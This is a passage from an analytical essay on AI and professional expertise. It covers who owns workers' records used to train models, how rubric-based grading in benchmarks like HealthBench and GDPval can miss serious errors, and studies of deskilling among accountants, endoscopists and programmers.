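Ekelhart and colleagues object to simple individual ownership of expertise because workers develop their judgment with the help of colleagues, clients and the employer's resources. The employer also pays for the systems and has to keep clients' information confidential. So even someone who thinks the present division is unfair has to decide how much of a support agent's skill belongs to the agent.

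Separating one person's contribution is also technically difficult. Ekelhart and colleagues trace one correction through a support system. The AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply, and a human agent replaces it with an approved exception for a customer in financial hardship. The company logs both versions. A quality team turns the correction into an example answer, which the assistant can look up in similar cases. Engineers then pair the good reply with the bad one and use such pairs to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how a larger model behaves. They later build the adapter into a new assistant.

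While the correction is in the log, the company can find it, credit the agent and delete it. The model answer may still have the agent's name attached, but it mixes the agent's judgment with company policy. Nobody can extract the correction from the adapter. The company could retrain without the correction if it had kept a suitable copy of the other data, but that is expensive. Methods for making a model "unlearn" something are approximate, can damage its other abilities and are hard to verify.

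Another argument for collective rights is that a company can delete a whole adapter but can't remove one agent's contribution from it. A union that controlled the records of everyone who trained the adapter could therefore demand a technically possible remedy, while an individual could not. Even deleting the adapter would fail if the company had already used its output to train another model, because that model would retain the skill.

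Ekelhart and colleagues propose that when an item enters the system, companies record who contributed it, for what purpose and under what confidentiality rules. They also want an exit procedure that lets departing workers take their own prompts, examples and skill files, with client details removed. At present, departing workers keep their know-how but lose access to everything they wrote down for the assistant, which the company continues to use. A portable copy would correct part of this imbalance without settling who owns the rest. But detailed records of who contributed what are also useful for monitoring, so a system meant to credit workers could help the employer watch them more closely.

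If the law gave workers ownership of their work records, many employers would presumably ask new hires to sign it away in their contracts, as they already do with inventions. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that organizations such as cooperatives or nonprofits negotiate with AI developers on behalf of the people who create data, over permitted uses and transparency as well as money. Because these organizations could represent people at many companies, they might stop a developer from buying similar records elsewhere. Freelancers would need legal protection to bargain collectively in the United States, where independent contractors who agree on a price can violate antitrust law.

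Workers can also gain control without owning their work records. The Norwegian metalworkers' data agreements of the 1970s gave the union a say over new systems before companies installed them. Such a right is easier to enforce than a claim on a model already trained on those records.

### Renting the model

An employer that owns every record of its workers' expertise may still have to rent the model it trains on those records. Tholen (2026), in *From human capital to asset ownership*, describes AI as a "productive rentier asset". "Rent" here means income from controlling access to something scarce, whereas Gans and Landry's model uses the word for a worker's gain from having a job. Tholen calls AI productive because it takes over tasks as well as earning rent, while land can earn rent without changing how anyone works.

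Tholen thinks AI weakens educated workers in two ways. First, employers who can buy expertise cheaply have less need of the people who have it, and competition among AI suppliers reduces that need further by lowering the price. Cullen and colleagues' model has the same mechanism. Second, Tholen argues that a few companies control the cloud platforms, proprietary models and chips that AI tools depend on, and customers find it costly to leave, so these companies can take much of the gain for themselves.

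A supplier's fee could cancel what workers win by bargaining jointly. In the earlier example, an AI system that produced 12 in each post raised their wage from 5 to 6. If the supplier charges the employer 2 per post, the gain goes to the supplier, only 10 remains to divide, and the wage is 5 again.

Whether suppliers take this much is uncertain. Tholen cites an objection from the Marxist critics Maher and Aquanno that if any return on a scarce asset counts as rent, nobody can tell rent from ordinary profit. They argue that real rents would produce persistently above-average profits, and that even leading technology firms don't earn these. Tholen replies that the argument is about how AI owners earn their income and doesn't require unusually high profits. This reply is a reasonable defense of the concept, but it weakens the claim that suppliers capture the gains. If their profits are not unusual,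 more of the gains may be going to employers or customers, or toward the cost of chips and electricity.

A supplier controls the model even if it earns only ordinary profits, so a union that wins the right to have errors corrected may need the supplier's agreement as well as the employer's.

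## Specialists hired to write the standards that AI models are graded on

Records of ordinary work contain only what workers happened to do. AI developers who want something more specific hire doctors, lawyers, bankers and other specialists to set tasks and write down what a good answer should contain. Unlike Meta's employees, these specialists have agreed to train a model and are paid for it. They write the criteria, so they seem to have a direct say over the standard, as NUMMI's teams did. But the developer decides which criteria to use, how much each one counts and who applies them.

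### How a rubric becomes a training signal

A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution or run code to see whether it works, but it can't check medical advice or a legal memo that way. For such work, developers can score a model's answer with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes how developers train models with them.

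In the simplest arrangement, a specialist writes a task, a good answer and a rubric. The model in training then writes several answers of its own, and a grader, usually another model, decides which criteria each answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the score as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall had a weight of 0.9.

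Suppose someone asks a model what to do about a sprained ankle, and a doctor has written four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get medical help if the ankle can't bear weight | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Doesn't suggest exercising through the pain | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Recommends rest and ice | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Says how long recovery usually takes | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
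| Score | | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 2.9/2.9 = 1.00 |

Answer B also says to take 4,000 milligrams of ibuprofen every six hours, ten times an ordinary 400-milligram dose. The doctor was thinking about ankles and wrote nothing about painkillers, so the dangerous answer gets a perfect score.

Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each question. Their training method makes the model more likely to give answers that score above the group's average and less likely to give those that score below it. If A and B were the only two answers, the average would be 0.95, and training would push the model toward B.

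Specialists don't always write the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues mostly had AI models write rubrics from reference answers, and compared this with other methods on 1,000 medical conversations. A small model trained to imitate experts' answers scored 20.4 percent. Training on physicians' rubrics raised the score to 34.8 percent. AI-written rubrics did about as well, at 35.9 percent, when they were based on reference answers, and scored 32.0 percent when they were not. A developer may therefore need a specialist's example answer more than the specialist's criteria, and can let a model decide which features of the answer matter.

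The method that scored best overall did not use fixed weights for the criteria. The grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing weights by hand, but a specialist who considers one criterion essential can no longer check how much it counted.

### Errors that no criterion covers

The ankle example is invented, but the problem does occur. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model plant one error, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning, in each of another model's answers to medical questions. They then scored the original and altered answers with the rubric from the benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models). Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, and in 80 percent of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

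On all three benchmarks tested, the most common result was a tie. A second measure was how often the original beat the version with the error, with a tie counted as half a win, so 0.5 is no better than chance. HealthBench, OpenAI's main medical benchmark, reached only 0.599. HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians, was close to 0.5. It has about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench, so a planted error is less likely to be covered by one of them.

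Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers largely agreed that these mattered. A physician can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every false statement a model might add. The engineers who built PUFF had a similar problem with their specialist's rules, so they ran the program and showed the specialist its mistakes. A physician who writes a rubric once and leaves the project never sees the bad answers it fails to catch.

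Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. With a criterion added for each known type of error, the grader caught 91 percent of fabricated evidence, but it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. Next they had a model search for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs that had tied. The model flagged the planted error in about 78 percent of the pairs. It also flagged claims in 55 percent of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

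A legal benchmark listed alongside Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is stricter, giving no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination (a false statement that matters to the work), even if it meets every criterion in the rubric. Three judges grade each document against the rubric, and the grader checks for hallucinations using the source documents supplied with the task. This works for a contract dispute with a fixed file of evidence, but less well for a patient's question that comes with no such file.

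The planted errors show that a high rubric score is weak evidence that an answer contains no serious mistake, though they don't show how often models make such errors on their own.

### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 after working with 262 physicians in 60 countries and collecting 5,000 health conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria, most of them written for a single conversation each. *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* adds that several physicians validated another 34 "consensus" criteria on critical matters such as when to send someone to an emergency room.

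OpenAI also had physicians judge whether models' answers met the consensus criteria, to compare their judgments with those of its automatic grader. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

The physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion "met" would usually be right without assessing anything. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which scores the grader separately on "met" and "not met" and averages the two. A grader that always chose "met" would get about 0.44. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Google's Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for the physicians when each was compared with the others.

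The model graders therefore agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with one another. This is a good reason to use them, since no group of physicians could grade millions of training answers. But when two physicians disagree, the grader's agreement with one of them doesn't show which one is right, and training still treats the grader's score as the standard.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in their judgments, while the criterion they were applying explained 15.8 percent. The rest depended on the particular case. Physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written cases would therefore settle some disputes, though probably not many, because missing information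 accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

A developer can also change the standard by changing the grader, even if the rubric stays the same. *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation but stricter on the consensus criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared GPT-5.1 with a grader adjusted to match physicians. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models tested.

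Developers now mostly report scores on HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. Scores are adjusted for length because long answers can do better with automatic graders. In the results published with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in the second half of 2026, that model scored 63.4 percent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9 percent, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5 percent. These scores measure how far answers met the physicians' criteria, not how often the advice was correct.

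OpenAI created this benchmark and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models. Claude Fable 5 finished slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results don't suggest crude favoritism. Still, a competitor that thinks a criterion is wrong has to persuade OpenAI to change it or accept the lower score.

### GDPval

HealthBench covers one profession. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, set out in *GDPval* to measure how well models do work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. They picked nine large sectors of the U.S. economy and, within each, chose the occupations whose workers earn the most in total and that can be done mainly on a computer.

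Specialists needed at least four years' experience, and the average was 14. Applicants also needed a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each specialist wrote tasks based on real work and supplied a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task took a professional about seven hours on average. Other specialists reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks at least three times.

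In GDPval's main method of grading, specialists from the relevant occupation saw the request and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, then ranked them and explained why. Each comparison took more than an hour. The specialists had no rubric, so they could judge qualities that are hard to write down as criteria, such as whether a report looks professional. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because some models had a recognizable style and xAI's Grok occasionally gave its own name. Specialists agreed with one another 71 percent of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time.

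GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues also gave the models full instructions, whereas professionals often have to work out what a client wants. When they cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. GDPval therefore tests models on the parts of these jobs that are easiest to separate from the workplace.

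Models have improved quickly on those parts. In 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

More recent scores answer a different question. In July, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) used GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which compares models with one another. It gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, the chance that model A beats model B is

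P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' November 2026 ranking with a rating of 1866. Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) are effectively tied with it. The reference model, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is fixed at 1600, so Opus 5.5 should win about 82 percent of comparisons against it.

These ratings don't show how the models compare with professionals, and professionals may no longer be doing the judging. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* describes an earlier version in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the better piece of work. Specialists had written the tasks, but the choice depended on the model's own standard of good work. Using a model is much cheaper than paying for an hour of a specialist's time, and it may be accurate enough to rank models. But if the judge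 and the models it ranks make the same mistake about, say, what an auditor needs to see, the ranking won't reveal it.

### The firms that recruit specialists

AI developers often find specialists through firms that recruit them and sell the data they produce. Mercor, one of the largest, pays more than 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), which cites The New York Times. That averages about $130 each a day, though rates and hours vary widely. Mercor has advertised for a physicist specializing in general relativity and for a physician who knows Rwanda's primary care system. Investors valued the company at $10 billion in October 2025, and by July 2026 it was reportedly discussing a valuation of twice that.

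Its competitors include Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake, a recruiting company whose annualized revenue reached $1 billion in April 2026. Some also write tests. Artificial Analysis lists a benchmark from Surge on reading professional documents and one from Handshake on interpreting scientific images. A firm that sells training data and writes tests has an obvious interest in testing the skills that models learn from its data.

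Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, the kind of work junior bankers do.

Contractors told reporters that the work often got worse after they started. Amanda Brown, a biology professor in Texas who worked through Mercor and Handshake, said the hours grew and the deadlines tightened. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech pathologist who corrected a model's Portuguese for Mercor, said her corrections became unnecessary within about a week because the model had learned from them. Human Resources Director chose these few accounts for an article critical of the industry, but they fit Gans and Landry's point that training a system can pay well only until the system has learned.

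Time pressure also affects the standard. In the article, a worker who rated answers from Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic, said her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. If she runs out of time to check a claim and rates the answer anyway, her guess enters the training data as a considered judgment. GDPval's specialists spent over an hour on each comparison and still disagreed 29 percent of the time.

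In May 2025, a worker sued Surge, claiming that it misclassified the people who train AI models as independent contractors and so denied them employee benefits. That September, Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale employee over confidential business documents the employee had allegedly taken. That suit concerned Scale's own trade secrets, not who owns the specialists' know-how.

Under American copyright law, contractors, unlike employees, generally own what they write until they sign it over. The two sides can also agree in writing to treat certain kinds of commissioned work as made for hire. These include tests and "answer material for a test", a description that fits a task with a reference answer fairly well.

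The company therefore needs the contractor's signature, and the contractor can refuse or ask for more before signing. Like workers who sell their records separately, few contractors can bargain effectively unless they have rare knowledge, such as expertise on Rwandan clinics. Once the contractor has signed, the company can generally reuse the rubric for later models without paying again. Such contracts also commonly forbid contractors to discuss the work, so a specialist who thinks a colleague's criterion is wrong may be unable to tell anyone outside the project.

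A contractor's former employer may object too. A bank's confidentiality rules may protect its documents and client information, but they are hard to apply to a former banker's sense of which assumptions look unrealistic.

### Rubrics and professional guidelines

A medical association that publishes a treatment guideline also decides what counts as good work. It usually names the panel that wrote the guideline, cites the evidence and dates each edition, so doctors who disagree know whom to challenge. They can publish their objections, press for a revision, or depart from the guideline for a particular patient if they can justify it. Guidelines still have problems, including slow updates and panel members with ties to drug companies.

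A company that commissions rubrics makes many of the same decisions with fewer obligations to explain them. For example, OpenAI's requirement that GDPval specialists have a record of promotion favors people whose work pleased their managers. Promotion is a reasonable sign of competence, but requiring it may also favor one view of the job. A nurse who was passed over for promotion after objecting to short staffing might judge a staffing plan differently from one who was promoted.

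*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI research neglects real treatment outcomes, compared HealthBench Professional's 1,135 criteria with published guidelines. An AI model did much of the comparison, and people checked the results.

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline cited doesn't mention it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
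| The guideline says evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |
| Not a medical claim, such as a point about format | 150 |

Guidelines supported 89 percent of the 985 medical criteria and contradicted 28. The physicians who wrote those 28 weren't necessarily wrong, because a guideline can be out of date or unsuitable for the patient in the case. But a grader that marks an answer against one of these criteria has no information about the dispute. If developers train a model on such a criterion, the model learns one side of the dispute as the right answer.

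Linking criteria to guidelines would make such conflicts easier to find. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this with 1,536 items written by physicians in China. Each medical criterion points to a passage in a particular version of a source, so when the source changes, someone can look up which criteria need revising.

The benchmark's results also show why guidelines can't replace specialists. The ten models tested scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on knowledge of the guidelines, but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on real laboratory cases. In those cases they were fairly good at identifying the relevant patient information, but poor at matching it to the right evidence and recommending what to do. Polanyi said much the same of medical students who had memorized the textbook. Someone still has to judge whether a guideline applies to a particular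 patient, and a rubric written for a single case can record that judgment.

### What outsiders can challenge

The best argument for rubrics is that people can read them. Outside researchers could compare HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines, plant errors in answers and analyze physicians' disagreements because OpenAI had published the criteria or the judgments. Nobody could examine the support assistant that learned from top agents' chats in these ways, because its standard existed only in the model's parameters. A specialist who objects to a written criterion can quote it and propose a replacement without retraining a model.

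This benefit disappears if the rubric is secret. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 scored 43.2 percent on "Management Consulting Tasks", a test it labels internal. An experienced consultant cannot tell whether those tasks are graded on sound advice or attractive slides. But companies have a good reason to keep some tests private, because a model trained on a published test may score well without having the skill. OpenAI compromised by releasing 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks.

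Rubrics used for training deserve at least as much scrutiny as those used for testing, because they shape what a model does for every user. Gunjal and colleagues released their training rubrics, but a company that has paid specialists for thousands of rubrics has little reason to give them to competitors. The specialists may not know what became of their work. A doctor who wrote "says to get medical help if the ankle can't bear weight" as an essential criterion can't tell from the finished model whether the company kept it as essential, made it less important or dropped it.

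## Skill loss among accountants, endoscopists and programmers

The doctors who write rubrics for AI developers mostly learned medicine before AI models could help. Doctors who train with such models may never learn to judge a case alone, and experienced doctors who rely on them may get worse at it. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the same problem among people who supervised automated industrial plants and aircraft. Researchers have since looked for it in office and hospital work, with mixed results.

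### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge wrote that engineers who automate a plant leave the operator with the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Usually this means watching the computer and taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from a computer can be harder than running the process by hand used to be. An experienced operator needs only a few adjustments to move a process smoothly to a new setting, such as a higher temperature. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. An operator who has spent a long time only watching a computer run the process may be back at the beginner's level. Operators also tend to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual.

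Diagnosing a fault depends on knowledge that people acquire by trying things and seeing the results, and that they recall more easily if they use it often. The first people to supervise automated plants had run plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

Watching is also difficult, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen, which Bainbridge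 called "an impossible task".

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practice. Her paper draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. It explains why skill should decline, but not how fast or in which jobs.

### Lost, never learned or unused

Someone who does badly without an AI tool may have lost the skill, may never have learned it, or may have it but not be using it. For example, an experienced proofreader who skims a text because software has already checked it still knows how to spot errors, but isn't looking for them.

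| | Before the tool | Without the tool | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Could do the work | Does worse, even with full attention | Practice |
| Skill never learned | Couldn't do the work | Still can't | Training from the beginning |
| Unused skill | Could do the work | Recovers once they pay attention | A reason to pay attention |

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls the first two deskilling and never-skilling. Deskilling here means a fall in a person's skill, not in the skill a job requires. The paper also describes "mis-skilling", in which someone seems to be learning but picks up a flawed method. It cites an experiment in which medical students diagnosed less accurately with misleading AI explanations than with none.

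A single test after the tool is removed can't always show which of these effects caused a low score, and each calls for a different remedy.

### Accountants who forgot a task

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The researchers had set out to learn about automation in general, and were surprised to hear from experienced accountants who were struggling with a task that the firm's software had done for seven years.

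The task was to keep track of how clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lose value, which companies often have to calculate differently for their accounts and for tax. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. In its accounts, the client spreads the cost evenly over ten years, while for tax it can deduct a quarter of the remaining value each year. After one year the accounts show a loss of value of €10,000 and the tax return shows €25,000, a difference of €15,000. After two years the totals are €20,000 and €43,750, and the difference is €23,750. An accountant has to record these differences for every asset. If nobody does so for several years, the source of a mismatch becomes hard to trace.

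In 2008 the firm bought specialized software for this task, and it worked very well. Its reports looked exactly like the tax office's own form. The tax office had regularly asked about errors and unclear figures, but now it rarely needed to, so the accountants had fewer occasions to explain their figures.

The accountants gradually stopped following the calculations. The software could show how it had reached a result, but they rarely looked. They stopped keeping up with tax law, because the supplier updated the software whenever the law changed. The firm sent one accountant to outside training and had that person teach the others. One of them, whom the researchers call Amy, often didn't pay attention because the rules were already "thought out behind the software". The accountants also stopped examining the finished reports. When the tax office asked a question, a colleague called Mary copied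 and pasted the answer the software suggested.

Managers saw only that the work took less time and the reports were correct. They encouraged training but didn't require it, and they never tested whether anyone could still do the task.

In 2015 senior managers decided to replace the software with a general accounting system, to simplify the firm's computing. They didn't realize how much the old software did. The accountant who had received the outside training left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the accountants hadn't known they needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier to work out the correct figures.

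All three effects seem to have contributed. Sue, who had long experience of the task, had apparently lost some of her skill. Amy and Mary had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the more difficult parts. They had all stopped checking reports, even those they could have understood.

The loss was reversible. The accountants studied tax law and old client records, and worked backward from the software's spreadsheets to see how it had done the calculations. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, though the team leader called the change "really excruciating times".

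Rinta-Kahila and colleagues based this account on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. The interviewees recalled events from years earlier, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. The evidence that the firm could no longer do the task properly is stronger, because outsiders discovered the errors.

The software's supplier ended up with the knowledge and more bargaining power over the firm, while the accountants remained legally responsible for the figures. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought the team had simply become complacent. He may well be right that the software was worth having. The firm's mistake was to let its only independent check disappear and then remove the software.

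### Colonoscopies in four Polish centers

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the colon with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools can analyze the video and highlight possible growths.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors did without AI once they had become used to it. Four centers in Poland had introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, a total of 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced endoscopists.

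The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

A change in the patients might have caused the fall, since older people have more adenomas. HMP Global Learning Network gives the results of an analysis that allowed for age and sex. It used odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

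- before AI, 0.284 / 0.716 = 0.40
- after AI, 0.224 / 0.776 = 0.29

The second figure is 0.73 times the first. Adjusting for age and sex gives a ratio of 0.69, so those factors don't explain the drop. The adjustment was worth making because patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of younger patients.

The comparison between the periods before and after AI arrived was not randomized, although examinations in the later period were randomly assigned to use AI or not, so doctors could not save it for certain patients. The study had no similar group of doctors who never received AI, so a heavier workload or some other change in those months could have lowered the rate.

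The decline could also be due to chance. According to The Hospitalist, it was larger in centers that started with higher rates, which the researchers took to mean that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But after an unusually good three months, a center's rate will tend to fall anyway, as happens with support agents at the top of a ranking.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to forget how to recognize an adenoma, especially as they were still doing some examinations without AI. They may instead have searched less actively because they had got used to waiting for the tool to point things out. The researchers are careful on this point, and refer to a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour".

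Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, suggested the opposite. A commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". The Polish study is therefore a good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI makes endoscopists less skilled.

### Cancer specialists and "intuition rust"

A longer study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), followed 42 hospital staff who plan radiation treatment, which has to destroy a tumor while sparing the organs around it. They worked at a North American hospital system during its first year with an AI planning tool. The study included 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which participants talked through their work.

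The tool did well on the usual measures, making planning 15 percent faster and staff more confident. But after a few months, some staff began to worry. One specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Another participant accepted a suggestion without knowing why the AI had made it.

The methods Ehsan and colleagues used can't establish their conclusion that the clinicians' manual skills atrophied. Interviews can reveal that people approve plans faster and feel less sure of themselves. The specialists' remarks are better evidence that they weren't using their skills than that they had lost them. To show that the clinicians had become worse at planning, the researchers would have needed to compare plans made without AI at the start and end of the year. Even that would be difficult, because several plans may suit the same patient.

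When staff raised their concerns, the researchers added a display showing who had made each earlier decision about a patient, when and why. It was meant to help clinicians question the AI's plan by letting them see how colleagues had reasoned. Only clinicians could see these records, and the hospital kept them apart from performance data so that they wouldn't help managers monitor staff.

### Programmers learning a new library

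Programmers often have to learn a new library, a collection of ready-made code for a particular purpose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether an AI assistant interferes with this learning. They did the research through a fellowship program at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no commercial interest in finding harm.

The experiment involved 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other code runs. They all had instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas and could read and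 find errors in code that used it.

The researchers struggled to keep the comparison group from using AI. In an early pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions. The researchers then switched to another recruiting platform, where they could check screen recordings.

In the main experiment, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than the group without AI, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. This is about 15 percent of the available points, although the paper gives 17 percent, and Anthropic's summary reports averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

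The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because programmers without AI had more practice at it. In the recordings, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Several of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people who fixed them had to learn material that the quiz later covered.

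How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| Way of using AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
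| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then let AI take over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had AI find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the average programmer without AI. Those who kept asking it to fix their errors were the slowest and learned the least. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than time spent on it.

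But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Someone who asks about concepts may be more curious or a better programmer to begin with. The experiment provides much better evidence that access to AI reduced learning than it does that any particular habit would prevent the reduction.

The study also measured only what people knew within about an hour of starting. The participants earned a flat fee and had no need to use Trio again, so they had less reason to learn it than an employee would. Some in the AI group later said they had been "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention. The study tested how well people acquired a new skill, so it can't show whether experienced programmers lose what they already know.

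### Later studies of learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin expected AI agents to reduce learning further, because agents leave the programmer with even less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports this prediction, reporting that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Making help cheaper led people to ask for it more often, and those who asked did worse once help was removed. But people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

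Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practicing competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for a pattern in their practice records that may indicate AI use. Ordinary users who showed more of this pattern improved more slowly. The study found no such link among users who had made the rosters of elite contests. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached a leading university contest, a larger shift toward the pattern was associated with better performance without AI.

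One explanation is that requiring people to qualify for these contests without AI selects for those who used it to learn rather than to avoid practice. Two programmers may submit equally good work with AI, and an employer would have to test them without it to find out which of them could do the work alone.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a related gap in the evidence. In experiments, AI has repeatedly improved people's immediate results while their later unassisted ability stayed flat or declined, depending heavily on how they used it. But the experiments are small, and company data on AI use show how people apply skills they already have, not whether they are gaining new ones. The paper therefore doesn't conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale. People can also learn from AI at work, as did the support agents who stayed faster when their assistant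 failed.

### When losing a skill is acceptable

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gears by hand, a skill that drivers of automatic cars no longer need. This argument holds if nobody will have to do the work without the tool and nobody needs the skill to check the result. Shen and Tamkin made the same distinction when they left code writing out of their quiz. A programmer can easily look up a forgotten command, but someone who can't read code can't tell whether the AI's version is right.

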